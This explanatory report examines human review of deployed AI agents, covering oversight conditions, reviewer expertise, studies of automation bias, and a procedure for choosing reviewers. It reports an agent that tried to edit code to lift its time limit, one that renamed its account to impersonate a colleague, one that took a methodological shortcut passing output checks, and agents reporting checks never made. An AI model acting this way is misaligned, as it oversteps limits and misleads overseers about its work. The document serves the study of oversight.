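# Human Review of Deployed AI Agents: Who Reads the Logs and What They Need to Know

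## Who reviews an AI agent's work, and what they look at

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal by taking a series of actions through software tools, such as logging in to a website, running code, editing a customer's record or moving money. Agents make mistakes, so organisations that use them usually have people check their actions before, during or after those actions take effect. A user may approve actions as they come up, an employee may read the records afterwards, and sometimes a panel reviews difficult cases. The law requires human review for some high-risk uses.

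A reviewer is anyone who judges an agent's work, and reviewers differ a great deal in what they know. The reviewer of an agent that prepares company accounts may be an accountant, or may be the operations manager who bought the software and has never prepared accounts. Most people would expect the accountant to catch more mistakes, but many busy organisations will use the manager anyway. Whether that works depends on both the provider and the deployer. The provider, the company that builds or sells the AI system, decides what a reviewer can see. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, picks the reviewers.

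### Agents and their logs

Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with software that lets the model act. Passi and Singh describe the process in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society. The user states a goal, and the model interprets it and breaks it into a plan. An action layer then carries out the plan with tools, stored memory and outside services, while the model revises the plan as results come back. Any of these steps can go wrong. The model can misread the goal, the plan can rest on a false assumption, or a tool can fail halfway. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did. The gap exists because the user delegates the choice of method as well as the work.

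One example comes from Sakana AI, which in 2024 tested a system for automating scientific research. When some experiments exceeded the testers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. A reviewer who looked only at the final result would not have known about the attempted edit.

Reviewers can see what an agent did in its log, or trace, which is the stored record of a run. It contains the agent's instructions, steps, tool calls (requests to other software), results and any written reasoning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists many things an overseer has to follow, including the reasoning text, the tools the agent chose and the values it passed to them, its plans, its exchanges with other components, and the content it produced. Even small jobs generate a lot of material.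 Passi and Singh cite a run in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. The written reasoning is also poor evidence of what drove the agent, because it can be incomplete or wrong.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that gives a good idea of what reviewers read. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and waited. For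 the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting. The log contains 201 events over 22 minutes, including 98 actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

Anyone who reaches the right lines can see that this run went wrong, without special training. Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in 72% the log contained information contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The percentages are rough because an AI model annotated the runs and rated its confidence as high in fewer than half the records, but they suggest that logs are worth reading. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a human reader would have picked out the relevant line, or how much that reader would have needed to know.

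### Before, during and after the run

People can oversee an agent at three moments. The earliest is before it starts, when someone sets limits and gives directions, which Passi and Singh call steering. Limits include which folders and services the agent can reach, how much computing time it can use, and which actions need a person's approval. Directions include background on the task, corrections to a draft plan, or a partial solution for the agent to build on. Steering is difficult because the person has to foresee what might go wrong. In a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, the researchers argued over how much of the scientific method to write into an agent's instructions. The agent filled in whatever they left out, sometimes badly, but writing a method detailed enough to prevent this meant they had more or less done the job already.

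The next chance for review comes while the agent works, when a person can watch its actions, approve intermediate results, or stop it. Speed is the difficulty at this stage, so a good cue helps more than a complete view. The lead researcher in the same laboratory, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, showed them such a cue. The agent had to label moments in a video of a walking fruit fly according to whether a leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the lines don't rise and fall in opposite phase, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. Someone who knows how flies walk can check this in seconds. But Ryo pointed out that the check can miss some errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between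 them can shift every label by one video frame, while the code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible.

In after-the-fact review, a reviewer checks an agent's output and log once the run is over. Passi and Singh report that this is the most discussed practice in research, policy and industry. It gives the reviewer time, which live monitoring does not, but any harm may already have happened. It can also be very shallow, because many reviewers check only whether the final answer looks right.

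### What a reviewer needs

Passi and Singh argue that a person can oversee an agent effectively only if four conditions hold:

- Knowledge: the person understands what the system can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the person can see and interpret the agent's steps, assumptions, retrieved information and tool use as well as its final output.
- Control: the person can direct the agent, for example by restricting its tools or forbidding some courses of action.
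- Intervention: the person can step in early enough to pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the work before an error compounds.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a stop button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

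The knowledge condition covers two kinds of expertise, which different people often hold. Domain expertise is knowing the agent's field well enough to do or judge the task without the agent. System expertise is knowing how the agent works and how it typically fails. For example, it may invent a file that does not exist or drift from its instructions in a long session. Domain expertise depends on the specific task, not just on a person's job title. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a usage study by the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python. If she can state exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce, and catches the case the script mishandles at month-end, she is an expert at that task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is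 a beginner in that language.

A junior analyst may see exactly what an agent got wrong but lack the authority to stop it, while the department head who has that authority may never open the log. Passi and Singh advise deployers to name in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun, inspect its logs and contest an output before anyone relies on it. In high-stakes settings, they also want deployers to identify which domain expertise the judgement requires. Often all of this falls on one person by default. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's user is commonly its overseer too, and must grant permissions and judge each step "as a task expert" while trying to get a job done, even if the user lacks that expertise.

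### The fruit-fly case

The clearest example of why domain expertise might matter comes from the same biology laboratory, where the team was testing how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. In the experiment, a camera filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off, and tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to compare the flies' speeds with the light on and off.

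The laboratory's standard method is to average each fly's speed separately over the light-on and light-off frames, then average those figures across all the flies for each condition. If *n* flies have individual averages *m*₁ to *m*ₙ under one condition, the group result is (*m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ)/*n*. This gives every fly equal weight and lets the researchers see how much the flies differ from one another.

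The values in the agent's output file fell within the tolerance that the team had set for a correct answer. When the team went through how the agent had produced them, they found that it had skipped the per-fly step. It had picked a single fly with a lot of tracking data and reported that fly's *m* in place of the average across all the flies. The numbers came out right only because this fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's. Passi and Singh quote a verdict from their fieldwork, "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

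An error like this is a silent defect, which triggers no alarm or failed check and is visible only to someone who examines the substance of the work. To notice it, a reviewer needed the log and code, which showed the procedure, and needed to know that a biologist does the calculation for each fly first and then averages the results. A reader who didn't know this could have followed every line and thought the calculation looked sensible.

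The fly case seems to show that the reviewer needed domain knowledge, but it is a single case that Ryo recounted to the researchers afterwards, and nobody gave the same log to a non-biologist for comparison. A sharp programmer might also have wondered why the code used only one fly. Faults were easier to find than in most deployments because the team was looking for them, had time to look, and already knew the correct answer, which an organisation using an agent for real work usually does not. Controlled experiments on expertise are better evidence of how much domain knowledge adds. The fly case does show that an agent's work can pass a check of its output, even against a known answer, when a specialist would reject it.

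### Who reviews agents now

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest picture of current practice. The researchers surveyed people building agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, and based their main results on 86 systems in use or in pilot. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent runs for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. A person could keep up with runs this short, although an intervention can be as minor as answering the agent's question.

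In the survey, 23 of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation methods said that humans check their deployed agent's work. This is the source of the survey's best-known figure, that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". But respondents were asked to tick every method they used, and 52% also used an AI model to grade outputs, so the answers show that human checking is common but not that it is the main check. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also interviewed teams about what the human reviewers do. At one company, engineers carry out the fixes that an agent recommends for software incidents. At another, which automates insurance claims, an AI model scores its confidence in each response and sends the doubtful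 ones to experts.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and nearly all used agents several times a week. The researchers found four forms of oversight work: setting instructions and prohibitions in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it ran, and reviewing the result. When planning, developers often broke a large job into small pieces that they could test one at a time. They did very little monitoring. Most never went out of their way to read the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed, probably in part because small tasks finish quickly.

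Developers paid far more attention to review after the run. One approved every line, because colleagues would later rely on that developer to know exactly what the code did. But agents produce a great deal of code, people find it harder to read than their own, and each round of corrections means reading it all again. So the developers used shortcuts. They read the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries, file lists and function names. Several also simply trusted the agent when they did not know the technology. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language this developer had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said, adding that every line had "looked legit". Another usually had to trust the model when faced with an unfamiliar code library.

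Dhanorkar and colleagues call this a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Even though they were experienced professionals, the participants checked least carefully where they were least able to judge. The sample is small, though, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. This literature is also less independent than the number of titles suggests, since Samir Passi is an author of the interview study, the Data & Society primer, and the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh.

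Usage data cover far more people, but in far less depth. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

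The same study covered agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Some human involvement appeared in 73% of tool calls, falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits on the involvement Anthropic could see, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes mislabeled calls with no human involvement as having some. Some customers may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where a person can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects supervision to develop more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking an output takes the same expertise as producing it.

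Approval of single actions, the most visible form of review in that data, is already ceasing to be the default. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the person's approval with an automated check by default in new Claude Code sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change by reporting that users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of plans when the agent presented a whole plan. A plan may contain more to disagree with, and a person who knows the job can judge it more easily than a line of system commands.

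People seem to control the plan and leave the rest to the agent. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that users make about 70% of the decisions on what to do and only 20% of those on how to do it. The fruit-fly agent's shortcut was more or less a decision about how to do the task.

Public records of code review show a similar pattern. Programmers submit changes to a shared codebase as pull requests, which others can inspect before the changes go in. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same projects. About 71% of the agents' requests had some recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 58% of those, people and AI together 34%, and people alone 8%, so there was a record of human review for about 30% of all the agents' requests. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were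 commands to steer an agent, compared with fewer than 2% on requests by people. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a similar result from Duma and colleagues, who found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. These records may miss some human review, since a maintainer can read code without commenting. They may also overstate it. At the financial technology startup discussed in *Who Approved This?* (2026), coding agents acted through employees' own accounts, so an approval under a person's name might not mean that the person had reviewed anything.

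Almost none of these studies record what the reviewers knew. Pan and colleagues describe the people who validate outputs as "domain experts, operators, or end-users", and their survey's category for human checking combines expert review with crowdsourced ratings, citation checks and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. The 74% could therefore include both a physician who reads every output and a temp who fills in a rating scale. Anthropic's autonomy study counts sessions, which measure familiarity with the tool. Its expertise study uses an AI model to infer each user's level from the transcript, without checking the result against a licence or job record. Pull requests identify reviewers only by account name. The interviews come closest, recording how many years 17 people had been programming. There is similarly little evidence on the detection rate, the share of real errors that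 reviewers catch. The exception is an experiment that Anthropic commissioned before it changed Claude Code's default. Each of 1,053 paid testers was shown one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The experiment measured attention to single planted commands in a test environment, not how well people who know the field would judge the substance of an agent's work.

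### An invented example: repeat prescriptions

A hypothetical group of clinics uses an agent to renew repeat prescriptions for drugs that patients take for months or years. The agent handles 10,000 renewals a month, and each run produces a log. For each request, it opens the patient's record, checks that the drug and dose match the current prescription, looks up recent test results and other medicines, and then either issues the renewal or sets the request aside for a person.

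The clinics could ask clerks, pharmacists or physicians to review the work. Clerks know the records system and the clinics' procedures, so they would notice if the agent opened the wrong patient's file or renewed the same drug twice in a week. Pharmacists know doses, interactions and which drugs call for regular blood tests. Physicians know why a patient is taking the drug. Under the clinics' rules, a clerk or pharmacist can put a renewal on hold, but only a physician can change the treatment. None of them knows much about how the agent works. The only person who does is an engineer at the provider, who has no medical training.

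Suppose the agent renews a prescription at last year's dose for a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, but the patient's latest blood test shows that kidney function has fallen sharply. The renewal passes every automatic check, and a clerk would find nothing wrong because the name, drug and dose all match the record. The log shows that the agent retrieved the test result, so a pharmacist who read it would probably notice the problem. But reading all 10,000 logs at two minutes each would take about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs.

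## Choosing reviewers: what domain expertise changes

In the clinics example, a pharmacist would probably catch the wrong dose and a clerk would probably miss it. A deployer choosing which of them to pay needs to know how big that difference is. Experiments with programmers and physicians give a rough answer. People who know the field usually catch more errors than people who don't, sometimes several times as many, but they still miss a lot. An experiment with hiring and lending professionals also found that reviewers can know what is wrong with an AI system and still let it sway them.

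### Programmers supervising a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to build small software features in Python with a coding agent. Each participant did six tasks, and the researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks because of an obvious fault in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the other two. Participants had to pass the checks before handing the work over, but were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

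In one task, the code had to calculate what each member owed after refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Self-rated beginners in Python resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. People who often handed multi-step work to AI agents were not measurably better at catching an agent's mistakes. But someone can use agents every day without learning how they fail, so frequent use is not the same as system expertise.

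The skill figures are rough. Only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, so the beginners resolved about two defects in twelve, and one more success would have raised their rate to 25%. Participants rated their own skill, and the link between skill and success was only just statistically significant (*p* = .041). The difficulty of the task also mattered at least as much as who attempted it. Participants resolved the refund defect in 75% of attempts, but only one in twelve resolved a defect in code that merged overlapping class times. That code treated a class as overlapping if it began exactly when the previous one ended. Success varied so much between defects that a different set could easily have given a different overall rate.

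Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the silent defect, their confidence that the solution met every requirement was 4 or 5 out of 5. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. A deployer therefore can't count on reviewers to say when the work is beyond them.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what participants did before accepting the faulty code, which gives a breakdown of the 43 misses:

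- In 6, the participant relied on the supplied checks alone.
- In 23, the participant did more, but only in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5, the participant produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect and failed to fix it.

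In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced the evidence that would have exposed the problem. Most of these participants were making an effort but didn't know, or didn't think about, which part of the task was likely to go wrong. Domain expertise ought to help with this, but the researchers did not break the stages down by skill, so the experiment can't confirm that this is where the advanced programmers gained their advantage. The last group matters less for a reviewer, who may only have to flag an error for someone else to fix.

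### Where skill helped less

A larger experiment found no such advantage. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Each participant saw a short function with an assertion that a language model had written for it, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing. They were equally confident in both cases. Neither programming experience, Python skill, nor experience with assertions or language models predicted who would do well.

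The task may explain the different result. Participants saw the function and a plain description of it next to the assertion, so they had all the information they needed, but they had to follow the logic carefully and think of an awkward case. For a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, 92% of participants accepted the correct assertion, but only 10% spotted the faulty one, which broke when a list contained duplicates. Years of experience may not improve this kind of care much. The sample also included few real novices, since two-thirds were professional developers, and a narrow range of skill makes any effect of skill harder to detect. Together, the two experiments give only modest evidence that better programmers are better reviewers of code.

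*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied a task that required more domain knowledge. Twenty professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to use an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data contained no record of who had left, so by default the agent invented a "left the company" label from facts about each employee, then predicted the label from the same facts. The resulting model scored above 90% but could not predict who would leave. Data scientists call this error label leakage. It is a good example of a silent defect because the finished report looks better than one without the error would.

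Among participants who built a model, 7 of 9 novices (78%) and 4 of 6 experts (67%) produced one with this error and did not notice. These figures slightly understate the gap, because the only two people who showed they understood the problem were expert data scientists, and the two novices who avoided it never recognised the risk. Ma and colleagues conclude that expertise seems "necessary but not sufficient". Experts scored more than twice as high as novices on questions about what they had built, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the whole job to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing anything.

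The same participants then reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. About 70% objected that it had left out people who didn't use the product under study, a choice the text stated openly. Nobody, whatever their training, noticed that the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the correlation in the output was −0.005, which is practically zero. Catching that error required comparing a claim with a number, while the first error was visible to anyone reading the argument. The sample is small, the participants rated their own expertise, and they were mostly producing work rather than reviewing it, though many users of agents are in the same position.

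### Physicians given wrong advice

Medicine has larger studies that compare people whose training differs in ways an employer could check. Participants respond to a suggested diagnosis instead of an agent's log, but the problem is similar because a physician has to decide whether to accept an answer that may be wrong.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions each physician saw were wrong. Among the non-radiologists, 41.73% gave a wrong diagnosis on both of these cases and 17.32% got both right. Among the radiologists, 27.54% got both wrong and 28.26% got both right.

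With only two wrong suggestions per person, these figures are weak evidence about any individual. A physician who falls for bad advice half the time would get both cases wrong one time in four. The difference between the groups is more informative, and the overall scores support it. Among radiologists, 2.9% diagnosed half or fewer of the eight cases correctly, compared with 27.6% of the other physicians. Very poor performers were much rarer among the radiologists in this study, so specialist training is a valuable criterion when an organisation can't test each reviewer in depth.

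Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that they came from an AI system. The radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. A reviewer who claims to be sceptical of AI may therefore be no harder to mislead than anyone else. The effect of wrong advice also depended on the case. It did a lot of damage on X-rays where the reader had to know that disease is often missed behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. That knowledge is much more specific than knowing how to read a chest X-ray.

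*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

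| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups did almost equally well. An organisation that judged its reviewers by how they handle an AI system's correct work would therefore learn little about which ones to keep.

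These percentages don't carry over directly to real clinics. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how readers respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, so some of the fall may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion, not only from being misled by a wrong one.

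An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. The trade publication AuntMinnie, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, reports on another study in which readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI system failed to flag the cancer. Eye tracking showed they also spent less time looking at those cases. An agent that reports no problems could have a similar effect on a reviewer who reads its summary first.

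### Professionals who knew the AI could discriminate

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. Some chose without AI support. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The reviewers who failed in the earlier examples had to discover the problem themselves, but here the researchers told people using the generic system at the start that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

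The professionals followed the generic, discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main pattern as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still affected decisions. Without it, deciders tended to favour women. With the fair system this tendency disappeared, and with the generic system they discriminated against women and against Italian applicants.

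Before choosing, the deciders had each stated which kinds of applicant they favoured. These preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with an AI system as without one. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

This doesn't prove that professional knowledge is useless, because the study had no comparison group of laypeople, who might have done worse. The professionals were also doing something quite different from their normal work, predicting how well strangers would add up numbers or how much of a loan they would return in a game. The researchers paid them according to the performance of an applicant they chose, so most would have earned more by following either system, including the discriminatory one. That makes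 the experiment an artificial test of fairness, but fairly similar to a workplace where managers praise reviewers for speed or sales and nobody checks whom they turn down. The finding that matters for choosing reviewers is that qualified people did not reliably act on an explicit warning.

### Why knowledgeable reviewers still miss errors

The results are easier to reconcile if we separate the reasons reviewers fail. Some lack the knowledge to see the error, some have the knowledge but trust the system too much to use it, and some notice the error but have their own reasons to let it pass. Domain expertise directly fixes only the lack of knowledge.

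Missing knowledge explains the fruit-fly case, where a reviewer had to know that biologists average each fly separately. It probably also explains most of the failures among Dissanayake's programmers. Checking takes more work for someone who doesn't know the field, because they have to look everything up, and this makes accepting the answer more tempting. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more as an output gets harder to verify.

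Misplaced trust is a different problem, and a study of brain scans separates the two. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI assistance. Without AI, the inexperienced and very experienced readers each gave the lowest rating, "unremarkable", in 19 of 30 readings. When the AI raised false alarms, the inexperienced readers' figure dropped to 7 of 30, while the very experienced readers' stayed at 19. The groups are tiny, but the inexperienced readers evidently knew enough to dismiss many of these cases and changed their minds when the AI flagged them. In Dratsch's larger study, even veterans deferred to the AI, so experience reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

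Training in AI, including in how language models fail, doesn't seem to remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which one group of physicians received some erroneous advice from a language model and a control group received only error-free advice. All had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx reports that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the control group and 14 percentage points lower in the group exposed to errors. Since every participant had the training, the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

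Trust also shifts from one task to the next. Dissanayake's participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the exact size of the drop means little, but it fits the common experience of paying attention after a scare and then relaxing. Suggested remedies target reviewers' habits more than their knowledge. In *AI bias may impair accuracy*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposes showing how probable each output is, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Gaube and colleagues suggest giving physicians advice only when they ask for it, so that they look at the case first. None of these studies tested the remedies.

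A reviewer's own preferences call for a remedy other than expertise, because a more experienced recruiter can be just as biased. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, calls for clear guidelines on when to override the AI system, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases. The choice of reviewer still matters somewhat. For example, a sales manager whose bonus falls with every refund paid is a poor choice to review an agent's refusals of refunds.

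### Matching reviewers to errors

A reviewer's job title is a reasonable first guide to which errors they can spot, but in Gaube's results, people with the same title differed a lot. It is better to start from the errors the reviewer needs to spot. The procedure below is a suggestion that draws on these experiments, and no study has tested it as a whole.

The first step is to list the errors that matter. A deployer can collect them from past incidents, complaints and failed runs, and by asking people who do the job how new colleagues typically get it wrong. The list should include errors that leave the result looking fine, because automatic checks will catch many of the others. Errors that could cause serious or irreversible harm come first, even if they are rare.

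Next, the deployer writes down what would reveal each error, and what a person has to know to recognise it. Dissanayake and colleagues did the first part when they designed their tasks. For every silent defect, they recorded the observation that exposes it, such as the charge and equal refund that must add up to zero. If nobody in the organisation can fill in this column for an error, that is already a sign that it needs outside help. For the invented clinics, part of the list might look like this:

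| Error by the agent | What reveals it | What the reviewer must know | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the wrong patient's record | The record's name and date of birth don't match the request | How the clinics identify patients | Clerk |
| Keeps the old dose after kidney function has fallen | The latest blood test, read next to the dose | Which drugs leave the body through the kidneys, and how the dose should change | Pharmacist |
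| Renews a drug the patient no longer needs | The diagnosis and the notes of the last visit | Why the patient started the drug and when to stop it | Physician |
| Reports a check that it never made | The summary mentions a test result, but no tool call retrieved it | How to read the log, and that an agent's account of its work can be false | Engineer, or a clerk with training |

The table shows that no single person covers everything. A physician might know enough medicine for the second and third rows but not think to look for the missing tool call. The clinics can also use the table to avoid wasting a physician's time on comparing dates of birth.

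The last step is to test candidates on past cases, ideally real runs for which the organisation has since established the right answer. If there are too few real failures, an expert can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in otherwise correct runs. Candidates should work with the same log and time limit they would have on the job. A pharmacist who does well with ten minutes per renewal may do badly with two. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

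The test should score faulty and correct runs separately. If four of 40 runs are faulty, a candidate who approves everything gets 90% of the answers right but catches no errors. The first figure to check is the share of errors caught, broken down by type. The second is the share of correct runs wrongly rejected, because a reviewer who objects to everything is also useless. Candidates should also explain each objection, to show whether they found the error or rejected the run for the wrong reason.

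A handful of cases is not enough to test a candidate. If a candidate catches a share *p* of errors of a certain kind, the chance of catching all *n* such errors in a test is *pⁿ*. Someone who catches only half will get a perfect score on two errors a quarter of the time. With ten errors, that chance falls to about one in a thousand, though someone who catches 74% will still catch all ten about one time in twenty. A small organisation may not be able to put together ten cases for every important kind of error. If so, it can concentrate on the two or three kinds that would do the most damage and treat the results for the others as weak evidence.

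For decisions about people, a deployer can also use the test to check for the reviewer's own preferences. The deployer might include two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality, place them far apart, and compare the answers. Many such pairs across a team can reveal a pattern, though one pair proves little about one reviewer.

A candidate's confidence is weak evidence that they will review well. In Ma's study, people who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in the finished work, but their work was no better. Frequent use of AI agents is also weak evidence, at least until someone shows that it helps people catch errors. Years of experience deserve more weight, but an expert who admits to approving long outputs without reading them is a poor choice of reviewer.

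### When experts are scarce

Many organisations won't have the reviewers the table lists, or will have them for only a few hours a week. The response that needs the least expert time is to have experts write checks that others can apply. An accountant can explain in a minute that a charge and an equal refund must cancel out, and a clerk or a short program can then test this on every run. The clinics' pharmacist could list the drugs that depend on kidney function and state, for each one, how recent the blood test must be and which results should put the renewal on hold. Ryo's plot of the fly's two front legs is a check of this kind.

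Such checks only catch errors that the expert thought of in advance. The list of kidney drugs would not catch an interaction between two other medicines. An expert therefore still has to read some runs without a checklist and add to the checks when a new kind of error turns up.

The deployer can also reserve the expert for errors that only they can see. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a similar division of labour that developed in three experiments by a human and a team of AI agents. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human provided an extra check on whether the results made physical and scientific sense. The human caught only 12% of the supporting agents' errors in each of the first two experiments, and 26% in the third. This fits the idea that a scientist's time is better spent on the science than on debugging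 scripts, though it doesn't show that the arrangement was the best one.

If one in ten of the clinics' renewals involves a drug whose dose depends on kidney function, a pharmacist who reads only those logs would need about 33 hours a month instead of 333. The other renewals still carry risks, including some pharmaceutical ones, so the clinics would have to decide whether they can accept those risks.

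Another option is to train people from a neighbouring field. In Gaube's study, 17.32% of the non-radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, while 27.54% of the radiologists rejected neither, so a good test might find a few non-specialists who are better at a particular check than some specialists. Practice with feedback may help too. Dissanayake's participants resolved 27.8% of the silent defects in their first three tasks and, after seeing how those solutions had done, 51.4% in the next three. They may have learned to check better, or just realised that the experiment contained traps, and either effect could fade. Broad knowledge takes much longer to acquire. One designer in Ma's study spent the whole session asking the agent sensible questions about method but could not recall the specifics afterwards.

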